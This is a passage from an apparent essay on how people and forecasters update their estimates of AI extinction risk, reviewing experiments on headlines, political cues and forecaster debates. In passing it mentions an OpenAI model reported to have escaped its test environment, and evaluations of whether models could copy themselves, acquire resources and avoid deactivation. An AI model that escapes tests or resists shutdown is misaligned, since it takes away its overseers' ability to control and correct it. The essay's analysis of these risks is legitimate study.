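| Capability, existential risks | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
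| Likelihood, immediate risks | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about 6 or 7% of the length of the five-point scale. On the ten-point scale, the shift was only about 3% of the length and could be due to chance.

It's hard to say what this means for p(doom). After the first study, Hoes and Gilardi realised that the capability question probably mixed up likelihood and impact, so they added separate questions. But the clearest effect is still on the capability question, and someone can come to think AI capable of killing everyone without thinking it any more likely to do so. The ten-year likelihood question is closer to p(doom), but the main text reports how the catastrophe headlines affected those answers only for immediate risks. We therefore can't work out an implied likelihood ratio from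 the published averages, though we can for the AI Impacts polls.

The control group is also less useful than it could have been, because its members read nothing. Reading any five items about AI might raise people's opinion of what it can do.

Hoes and Gilardi provide good experimental evidence that catastrophe headlines affect people's judgements of AI, but almost no evidence about how the effect varies with people's politics. Although they balanced their samples for ideology, their main text doesn't break the effects down by party or ideology. Democrats and Republicans may have responded alike, or one side may have moved a lot and the other hardly at all.

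### The distraction hypothesis

Hoes and Gilardi were mainly interested in the dispute over whether people should discuss extinction at all. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that described stories about existential risk as "fearmongering" and called for discussion of "actual risks" instead. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar argument in *Scientific American* that year. Some critics add that the distraction benefits technology companies, because regulators worried about superintelligence have less time for biased hiring software.

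*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out a formal version of the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. The first premise is that such talk increases hype and investment and gives technology executives a prominent place in the debate. The second is that if it does these things, it distracts from present harms. The first is open to objection because ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry about existential risk, and the second because more investment in AI doesn't obviously stop anyone from dealing with its current harms.

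If ordinary readers have a fixed amount of concern, the hypothesis predicts that worrying more about extinction will make them worry less about bias, misinformation and jobs. People who read the catastrophe headlines should then have rated present harms lower than the control group did. The only sign of this was a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment. The larger third study didn't reproduce it, and its p-value is compatible with a fall of about 0.2 points at most.

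A Bayesian has no reason to let one of the two worries reduce the other. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will become extremely powerful soon. If it does, she puts extinction at 10% and mass unemployment at 60%; if it doesn't, she puts them at 0% and 20%. Her overall probabilities are then 5% for extinction and 40% for unemployment. If the headlines persuade her that extremely powerful AI is 60% likely, these should rise to 6% and 44%. Both rise because both depend on how capable AI becomes. The first study found this pattern, though the evidence for it was weaker in the third. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues more generally that people who are concerned about one danger from AI tend to be concerned about others.

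The experiments can't rule out other kinds of distraction. Participants rated each danger separately, and someone can rate job losses 8 out of 10 and then never think about them again. Officials and funders also have limited time and money, whatever they believe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reasonably treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Even so, the rivalry between the two camps may be mostly among people who argue about AI, since their audience seems able to worry about both camps' concerns.

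### A scientist or a journalist

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied both the message and its source in an experiment about AI's effect on the environment rather than extinction. Of 2,142 Americans, some read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050. Others read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. In each of these groups, half read a version that credited the information to scientists and half read one that credited it to the news. A control group read nothing.

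The content had a large effect. The control group averaged 8.5 on a scale from −100 to 100 for how AI will affect the environment. The good news raised the average by about 20 points whether it came from scientists or from the news. The bad news lowered it by 28 points when it came from scientists and 30 when it came from the news.

The source made a significant difference to only one outcome, whether people preferred an AI-enabled fridge. Good news raised that preference by 9 points more when it came from scientists than when it came from journalists (p = 0.036). With 14 outcomes and two kinds of message, chance should produce one or two significant differences, so this one is probably a fluke.

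This is surprising, because participants trusted scientists much more than the news media (about 74 against 47 out of 100 in the control group), and a Bayesian should give more weight to the source she trusts more. But the versions contained the same figures, and readers may have assumed that the journalist had got them from a scientist, as journalists usually do. Brodeur and colleagues planned to check whether the effects depended on trust in scientists and the media, but left that for later work. The source could therefore have mattered to a group of participants without this showing in the averages.

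The bad news about electricity also lowered people's expectations for AI's overall effect on humanity by about 10 points. Electricity consumption is hardly evidence about humanity's future under AI, so some participants were probably reporting their overall feeling about the technology. An extinction message could likewise make people more pessimistic about AI in general without changing their p(doom).

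In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) also randomised the content and source of messages about racial bias, automation and language models, and measured support for regulation.

### Parties, politicians and companies

Few people would feel disloyal for disagreeing with a scientist or journalist, so a politician from their own party is a stronger test of ideological stakes. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, surveyed nearly 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws. Each respondent heard about a candidate whose party (Democratic or Republican) and position on AI were chosen at random, and said whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

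Trump and Harris voters both favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republican candidates who wanted to stop states from regulating AI lost support among voters of both parties in strongly Republican states, but not elsewhere. If Republicans simply took their party's side on AI, a Republican candidate shouldn't have lost their support over his position. But respondents judged candidates and didn't report their own beliefs about AI afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether a politician's endorsement changes voters' views of a position.

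The same survey asked voters about five quotations from public figures. Toscano and Stone removed the names.

| Source of the quotation | Gist | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI should cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against working people | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up scientific progress | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | Cut red tape so American companies win | 35% |
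| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Respondents didn't know that the Pope or the venture capitalist was involved, so the result doesn't show that the Pope was the more persuasive source. They were comparing a mild request for conscience, which is difficult to oppose, with a sweeping claim about civilisation.

Adding the speakers' names wouldn't have fixed this. If 60% had agreed with a statement labelled "Pope Leo" and 32% with one labelled "Andreessen", the 28-point gap could have come from the statements, the speakers or both. To separate these effects, a researcher has to show each statement under different names, so that some people read Andreessen's words as the Pope's. Five statements and five speakers make 25 combinations, or 30 if each statement is also shown without a name.

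Studies of extinction risk have the same weakness. The items tested by the Existential Risk Observatory included a video of Elon Musk giving a "last warning", but no version in which someone else gave the same warning. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, AI experts read randomly assigned texts, each by a different named author. An expert who found a text implausible may have been reacting to its argument or to its author's reputation.

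Polls that name politicians also provide little evidence about the effect of party cues. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump, but it didn't ask a version without the names, so their effect can't be measured. Company names may now be party cues too. The Washington Times (2026) reported a Harris Poll survey in which opinions of most AI companies differed by party. Anthropic was an exception, with a gap of 1 point.

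In an experiment with 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy, including a control group, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested fictitious political statements about AI, automation and jobs, without party labels (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*). A pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People responded more to statements that contradicted their initial view of the technology, whether that view was positive or negative.

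Readers defending their existing opinions would have been expected to do the reverse. A Bayesian explanation is that people learn more from the side they have heard less of. A simpler explanation is that someone who already wants intervention has little room to want it more. Either way, the statements brought people's opinions closer together, unlike the balanced information in Kahan's nanotechnology experiment. That is mildly encouraging for AI risk messages, though jobs are a more familiar subject than extinction and nobody had told the participants which party to side with.

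Wang (2026) registered a trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, designed to change the motive directly. Participants reflect on an economic or a cultural group they belong to, or on neither, and then divide $100 between organisations that deal with different consequences of AI. Wang planned for 600 to 800 people, enough to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation between identity groups. Party or group effects on beliefs about AI could easily be smaller.

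### Persuading people and getting them to act

Some campaigners think extinction warnings don't work on the public. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper from the Seismic Foundation and others. The messages covered six themes, with three on each. Respondents answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst.

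Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand AI regulation, and they claim that extinction messages fail to mobilise people. This claim is about action, and someone who puts p(doom) at 30% can still choose the message about jobs because he can picture losing his job and has some idea what to ask his representative to do about it. The scores are also relative, so the theme in last place may still move people, just less than the other five. Nobody in the test reported a probability or had to sign anything.

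The test is therefore indirect even as a measure of action. Battiston and colleagues measured action more directly by linking to real petitions on Change.org. Almost 43% of their participants said they would sign one, and about 3% did. Opinion and willingness to act can evidently move in opposite directions. A statement that gave both sides of the argument raised demand for political intervention by 4 points, but optimistic or balanced statements lowered willingness to sign by about 3 points.

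Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction warnings have little effect. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Only the avoidance of death is a directional motive. The other two would hamper even someone who wanted the truth, much as Carlsmith accepted the argument for years without being able to picture the danger. The test cannot distinguish among the three. But Hoes and Gilardi's catastrophe headlines raised ratings of existential risk, when they should have lowered them if avoidance of death were strong enough to make people reject the claim.

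The failure may also have been temporary. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a warning of an AI apocalypse had gone viral, involving more than 100 million accounts on X and drawing responses from senators as far apart politically as Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz. Fortune attributes the change to a public backlash against AI, which had not begun when earlier warnings came out. The response is evidence that people paid attention to the warning, not that they believed it or acted on it.

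Campaigners may not have to choose one theme. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussing an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and ending with future dangers. The consultancy found that this order worked with conservative and liberal focus groups, but it didn't randomise the order, so another might have worked just as well.

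### Crossing the argument with the speaker's party

A direct test would vary the quality of the argument and the speaker's party independently, and measure p(doom). *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes a possible template, a 2013 experiment by Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus. They paired strong or weak arguments for a policy with strong or weak arguments against it, and presented each of the four pairings with no party cues, cues from non-polarised parties, or cues from polarised parties.

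A researcher could write one strong and one weak argument that AI may cause extinction, test their strength on people who aren't told who the speaker is, and then attribute each argument to a politician from the participant's own party or the other one. Suppose every participant starts with a 10% probability that AI will cause extinction, and that the strong argument deserves a likelihood ratio of 2 and the weak one 1.2. Suppose also that hearing an argument from one's own party multiplies the odds by a further 1.25, and hearing it from the other party by 0.8. The table compares a reader who considers both the argument and the speaker with one who considers only the speaker's party.

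| Speaker | Argument | Reader who weighs the argument | Reader who goes by party alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party | Strong | 22% | 22% |
| Own party | Weak | 14% | 22% |
| Other party | Strong | 15% | 10% |
| Other party | Weak | 10% | 10% |

Party affects both readers, so an effect of party alone would be weak evidence about motives. Comparing strong and weak arguments from the same speaker is more informative. For the reader who weighs the argument, the odds after the strong argument are 1.67 times the odds after the weak one, whoever the speaker is. Researchers should compare odds rather than percentage points, because the same weighting produces a larger percentage-point difference when the speaker is from the reader's own party (7 points) than when the speaker is from the other party (5 or 6).

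Even if participants judged arguments by the speaker's party alone, that would not prove motivated reasoning. Someone who can't judge an argument about AI may sensibly judge the person making it, and a strong argument full of facts should persuade her less if she thinks the politician making it invents facts. The researcher could reduce this problem by using arguments that rely on common knowledge, and by adding Little and Nunnari's order test, in which half the participants learn who the speaker is before reading the argument and half learn afterwards. If a strong argument from the other party loses its force only when people know the speaker in advance, they are probably reading it less fairly.

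Such an experiment would need about 8,700 participants to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the parties in the effect of argument quality, if answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. Asking for p(doom) beforehand would reduce that number, and adding the order test would increase it. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than 8,700 people, so the size is manageable, but nobody appears to have published an experiment of this kind with p(doom) as the outcome.

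## Long debates between forecasters who disagree about AI risk

At Harvard, people who had heard only a little about AI risk raised their estimates by 12 points in about an hour. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, has twice paid forecasters to debate AI risk for much longer, and both times the two sides ended almost as far apart as they started. That looks like stubbornness or motivated reasoning, and knowing how far ideal reasoners would have moved helps us judge whether it was.

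### Aumann's theorem

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesians who share a prior cannot disagree once their probabilities are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Each must also know that the other is rational, as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains.

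Suppose Anna and Ben both start at 10%, or odds of 1:9, and then each sees some private evidence. Anna's has a likelihood ratio of 4, which moves her to 4:9 (31%), and Ben's has a ratio of 0.5, which moves him to 0.5:9 (5%). They then tell each other only their percentages. Ben knows where Anna started, so he can work out that her evidence had a ratio of 4, even if she can't describe it, and he multiplies his own odds by 4. Anna likewise multiplies hers by 0.5. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both arrive at 2:9, or 18%.

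Two forecasters who share their evidence don't always end up somewhere between their original estimates. Suppose both start at 10%, and each then sees independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Each would enter the conversation at 31% and, after hearing the other's evidence, leave at 64%.

Real forecasters rarely meet Aumann's conditions. *The Unilateralist's Curse* notes that the shared prior is especially doubtful, and that people can't easily make their honest estimates common knowledge. In the AI debate, one forecaster may base a prior on how rarely the world changes abruptly, and another on the extinction of mammoths after humans arrived. They could agree on the weight of every later piece of evidence and still end up with very different estimates. Ben also has to trust Anna's reasoning. If he thinks her 31% reflects the views of her social circle, he will give it a likelihood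 ratio near 1 and barely change his own estimate.

A lasting disagreement shows that at least one of Aumann's conditions has failed. Motivated reasoning is only one possible cause.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, meaning generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The other 89 were experts, including AI researchers, think-tank staff who study existential risk, and people with a background in synthetic biology. Participants worked in teams, made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade one another.

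According to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, most of the prize money went to persuasive arguments, accurate forecasts of events smaller than extinction, and correct guesses about what other participants would say. The prize for guessing gave people a reason to study views they disagreed with.

| Median forecast for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
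| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |

Extinction here meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The experts' 3% is not far from the 5% median in surveys of AI researchers. Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers where there were good historical records, as with global warming or declarations of health emergencies, and differed most over events that had never happened. The experts gave higher figures for every extinction risk, and the difference was largest for AI.

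Four months of discussion hardly changed the forecasters' disagreement about AI risk. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if the participants were Bayesians methodically weighing evidence, but less so if they had limited reasoning ability and looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when no outcome would soon embarrass them. They note in support that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

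Both observations can be explained without assuming that people looked for confirmation. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses humans should forecast much like everyone else for 2024 and very differently for 2100. Peter McCluskey, one of the more concerned superforecasters, wrote afterwards that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people could consider AI progress hype. He could have overestimated other people's worry this way without wanting any particular answer about AI. Both observations also concern the worried participants, so they do little to explain why the superforecasters didn't change their minds. Even if people did look for confirmation, their existing beliefs could have biased the search without any group loyalty or career interest, which is the distinction Kahan draws.

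McCluskey's account, which Alexander quotes at length, suggests that the debate also lacked depth. The organisers asked participants to work on at least 15 of the tournament's 59 questions. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. His main success was with a participant who found it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable. But he probably had other objections that they didn't discuss.

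Alexander moved further than most participants. After reading the results, he lowered his estimate of AI extinction from 33% to between 20% and 25%, and joked that part of his brain would go on strike if he went any lower. In log-odds, this took him between a seventh and a quarter of the way to the experts' 3%. He gave the forecasters so little weight partly because he had already heard their arguments, as described by McCluskey, and thought they were bad. That may be a fair reason, but people who already think AI is dangerous will tend to find arguments for its safety weak.

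### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and one subject. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

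The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected them all to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk and paid for the study, recommended some of this group.

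Over eight weeks, the participants argued on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls with someone from the other side every fortnight. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics also had an extra series of essays to read, by Holden Karnofsky, on why this may be humanity's most important century, and could question AI risk specialists in three seminars. If long exposure to the case for AI risk were enough to persuade careful people, the sceptics should have become more concerned.

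The forecasters forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that, for a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The definition is narrower than what p(doom) covers, because it excludes a future in which AI systems permanently rule over a large and prosperous human population.

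| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one more corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. The concerned group's median odds were about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and about 208 times at the end, which closes 8% of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

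Much of even this small change came from the news. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to react to AI. Three of the six concerned participants who moved said they did so because of the policy response, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason. So at most three of the six moved because of the debate. The institute had also chosen people for their extreme views, and people who give extreme answers at first tend to give more moderate ones the second time, even without a debate.

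These changes are some evidence against a simple explanation based on motives. People who work on AI safety have a professional reason to keep presenting the danger as large, and they could easily have dismissed the new political interest as too little, too late. Several instead treated it as good news. It may also have flattered them, since people in their field had been asking for that attention for years.

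Participants in projects like this fairly often fail to converge. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in an adversarial collaboration described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually run a new study together, whereas the AI forecasters relied mostly on arguments.

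### What would change their minds

Much of the project was a search for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger dispute. Participants and staff proposed about 250. For each of the best 33, forecasters spent about ten minutes estimating how likely the event in question was by 2030 and what the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated what each forecaster's risk estimate should be if the event didn't happen, using the rule that the two estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average to the forecaster's starting estimate.

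Their example of a good crux shows how this works. A concerned participant at 25% thinks that some event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. Then

$$0.2\times 6.2\% + 0.8\times 29.7\% = 1.24\% + 23.76\% = 25\%.$$

To compare cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate how much uncertainty each answer would remove on average. Their scores correspond to a standard measure from information theory,

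$$H(p) = -p\log_{10} p-(1-p)\log_{10}(1-p),$$

which is zero when someone is certain and highest at 50%. At 25%, the participant's uncertainty is 0.244. After the event it would be 0.101, and after its absence 0.264, so on average it would be 0.232. Learning the answer would therefore remove about 5% of her uncertainty. The best question for the median concerned participant was about this good. For the median sceptic, the best question would remove nearly 10%, though from a much smaller amount of uncertainty. Both figures are probably too high, because the best of more than 30 rough answers will often be one where the person's errors happened to make the question look important.

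A question can be informative to each side without reducing their disagreement. The question most likely to reduce it asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the leading models could find ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues give the figures for a typical pair of forecasters, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

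| | Chance of the finding | Risk now | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, sceptic | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael, concerned | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap, in points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

If METR finds the dangerous abilities, the gap between Blake's and Yael's estimates will grow, because Yael's will rise much more than Blake's. The gap will shrink only if METR finds nothing, which both consider more likely. Using a compromise probability of 22% that METR finds the abilities, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, 1 point less than today. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, say answering the question would remove about 5% of the disagreement.

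This isn't strong evidence of closed minds. As the Forecasting Research Institute points out, if one question could be expected to settle most of a dispute, the two sides would already disagree less. The sceptics' low starting estimates also limit how likely they can consider a large increase. By the rule Carlsmith used, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think it more than 10% likely that her estimate will ever reach 1%.

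Participants were also unsure how they would react to future events. One question asked them to estimate the risk after two incidents in which AI kills people, the second worse than the first. The concerned group's median estimate was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour, which was lower than most of them had started with. Concerned participants had also often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet some lowered them sharply that same spring because of political interest in AI. If people predict their own updating this badly, a mismatch between what they said would change their estimates and what does change them is weak evidence of motivated reasoning.

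### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: that the groups misunderstood each other, that they expected different things by 2030, that they expected different things in the longer run, and that they had different views of the world.

They found moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement. Each group's list of the other's best arguments closely matched the list the other group had written for itself. Most participants said they were satisfied with their opponents, though one sceptic and three concerned participants were not, and some complained of being misunderstood. However, people may be able to summarise an argument without feeling its force, as Carlsmith found. Karger said in an interview for Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential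 risks* (2024) that there was no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement. Nobody has tried it, so there is little evidence either way.

The crux results are evidence against the idea that the disagreement is about the next few years, since no single question came close to closing the gap. But the researchers asked about each event separately. A sceptic who would barely react to one alarming event might react strongly to six, and dangerous developments would probably happen together.

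There is better evidence that the groups disagreed about the longer run. Both expected AI to surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned). But the median concerned participant thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. The sceptics expected delays from robotics, slow adoption and a long tail of tasks that still need people. Both groups also gave probabilities for a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human wellbeing.

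| First bad outcome from AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

These are medians, so the columns don't add up to 100%. They still show that the sceptics weren't protecting a belief that AI is harmless. One of the eleven wrote in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that the group broadly agreed that even a risk of 0.1% to 1% was frighteningly high. But the agreement between the sceptics and the concerned group is less impressive than it looks, because a sceptic can accept that AI might cause misery by the year 2700 without raising their estimate of the risk of extinction this century. The concerned group's median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100 was 32%, and the sceptics' was 1%.

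The fourth explanation, a difference in worldview, also has considerable support. The sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group thought that many things would have to go right for it to survive. One participant, under the alias Teshi, called these "default-success" and "default-failure" reasoning. Suppose there are five steps, each with an even chance of going well. If extinction requires all five to go badly, its probability is about 3%, but if survival requires all five to go well, the probability of extinction is about 97%. People could therefore agree on the odds of every step and still differ by that much because they treat different outcomes as the default. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which they probably aren't, since an AI that can outwit one safeguard is more likely to outwit the next.

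### Waiting for one's own side to move

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic's estimate would move to 1% if the typical superforecaster from the tournament put AI extinction at 5% or more, and to 0.02% otherwise. The median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five well-known alignment researchers (people who try to make AI systems do what humans intend) said they had halved their estimates, and would rise to about 32% otherwise. Even the answers to these questions would remove only about 1% of the median sceptic's uncertainty and 2% of the median concerned participant's.

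This could be conformity. A superforecaster may not want to be alone in disagreeing with people whose respect she values, which would be Kahan's identity protection in a small and unusual group. It could also be sensible deference. If she knows that other superforecasters weigh evidence as she does, and most of them become alarmed, they have probably seen something that would alarm her too. Rosenberg and colleagues think deference is more likely but say they haven't separated the two explanations.

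The numbers slightly favour deference over conformity. Someone who simply wanted to match her peers would move to 5% when they did, but the median sceptic expected to stop at 1%. However, people may not foresee how much they will conform. A researcher could test this by showing forecasters that their peers have moved, then asking some for a private estimate and others for one their peers will see. If forecasters follow their peers mainly when their estimates will be seen, that would suggest conformity.

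The groups gave much less weight to each other's authorities. Nine sceptics answered a question about alignment researchers becoming less worried, and seven said this would make no difference to them. One, under the alias Gus, explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they didn't convince him now, he wasn't sure he should follow them later. This resembles Kahan's experiment on scientists' credentials, in which people judged expertise by whether the expert agreed with their group. But a person who wanted the risk to be low could have welcomed the researchers' change of mind as vindication, so the seven sceptics' answers fit a general distrust of these researchers better than a wish for low estimates.

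### What forecasters got wrong, and whether they have moved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the results with the forecasts. AI had progressed faster than both groups expected, and the superforecasters had underestimated its progress more.

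| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

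Someone who had been undecided about which group understood AI progress better could use these figures as likelihood ratios. Each outcome favours the experts by a factor of 2 to 4. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this would be right only if the outcomes were independent. All four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so a fair ratio is much smaller, perhaps not far above 4 to 1.

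The ratio also measures the speed of progress, and being wrong about speed doesn't make someone wrong about extinction. After the tournament, the institute asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as a person across most tasks, would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of AI extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to only 1%. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the institute found no correlation between a person's accuracy and how worried they were about the long run. Readers therefore can't use the superforecasters' record to discredit or support the sceptics' p(doom).

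Superforecasters have since raised their estimates of AI's importance. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and in April and May 2026 it repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panellists used a scale from the writer Nate Silver on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups roughly halved in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17, without any organised debate. Superforecasters' median date for AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work is now 2047, three years earlier than the experts'.

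Even these revised forecasts may be too cautious. The panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half hours. One model reached three hours and six minutes while the survey was still open.

Forecasters can expect AI to matter more without expecting it to cause human extinction. About 70% of the superforecasters on the panel expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts. The institute's highlights include no new estimates of extinction risk, and the superforecasters on the panel may not be the same people who debated in 2023. The panel therefore shows that superforecasters respond to visible progress, but not whether the sceptics have become more worried about extinction.

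In 2023, the median sceptic said their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1% if METR found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, which Engagious discussed with its focus groups, is the kind of event the sceptics had in mind, although the question requires an evaluator to find all three abilities. Asking the same eleven people for new estimates after such events would be a better test than another debate, because they have already said how much each event should change their estimates.

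A sceptic who stayed at 0.1% after a clear finding would need to explain why, but she might have a good reason. One sceptic, under the alias James, listed several possible reasons in advance. The models might barely have the three abilities, might never use them outside a test, or might prompt people to build much better safeguards. He wrote this before any such finding, so he could not be accused of inventing excuses to dismiss one. A sceptic who thought of the same reasons only afterwards would deserve more suspicion.

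### Motives, priors or distrust of long arguments

Career stakes don't explain the whole pattern well. The concerned participants included people who work on AI safety, but most of the sceptics were generalists whose work didn't depend on AI being safe. If stakes were the main obstacle, the sceptics should have been much easier to persuade than the concerned participants, but they weren't. The sceptics did have a motive of their own, which was to protect their reputations for caution.

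The format may have given everyone a small motive to defend their own group's view. In Little and Nunnari's experiment, people who knew which side they would argue for read the evidence less fairly, even though they were assigned to that side at random. The institute's participants knew from the first day whether they were in the sceptical or the concerned group, and then spent weeks reading and writing as members of it. The moderators worked against this by having people summarise each other's views and search for cruxes together, but the format may still have biased people who arrived with little motive to favour either side. The institute could check by having new participants read the same material and record their estimates before they learn that there are two groups.

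Some of the sceptics' confidence is hard to justify, whatever its cause. Many of them stressed how uncertain long-range forecasting is. But if a sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance that the concerned group reasons correctly, and that 20% is the right estimate in that case, her own estimate should be at least 1%. To stay at 0.12%, she can give the group at most a 0.6% chance of being right, which is a very confident judgement about eleven thoughtful people. Doubts of this kind affect the concerned group's figure less. A participant at 20% who gave the sceptics an even chance of being right would fall only to about 10%. People generally handle small probabilities badly, so the sceptics' low figures don't show that they wanted to dismiss the danger.

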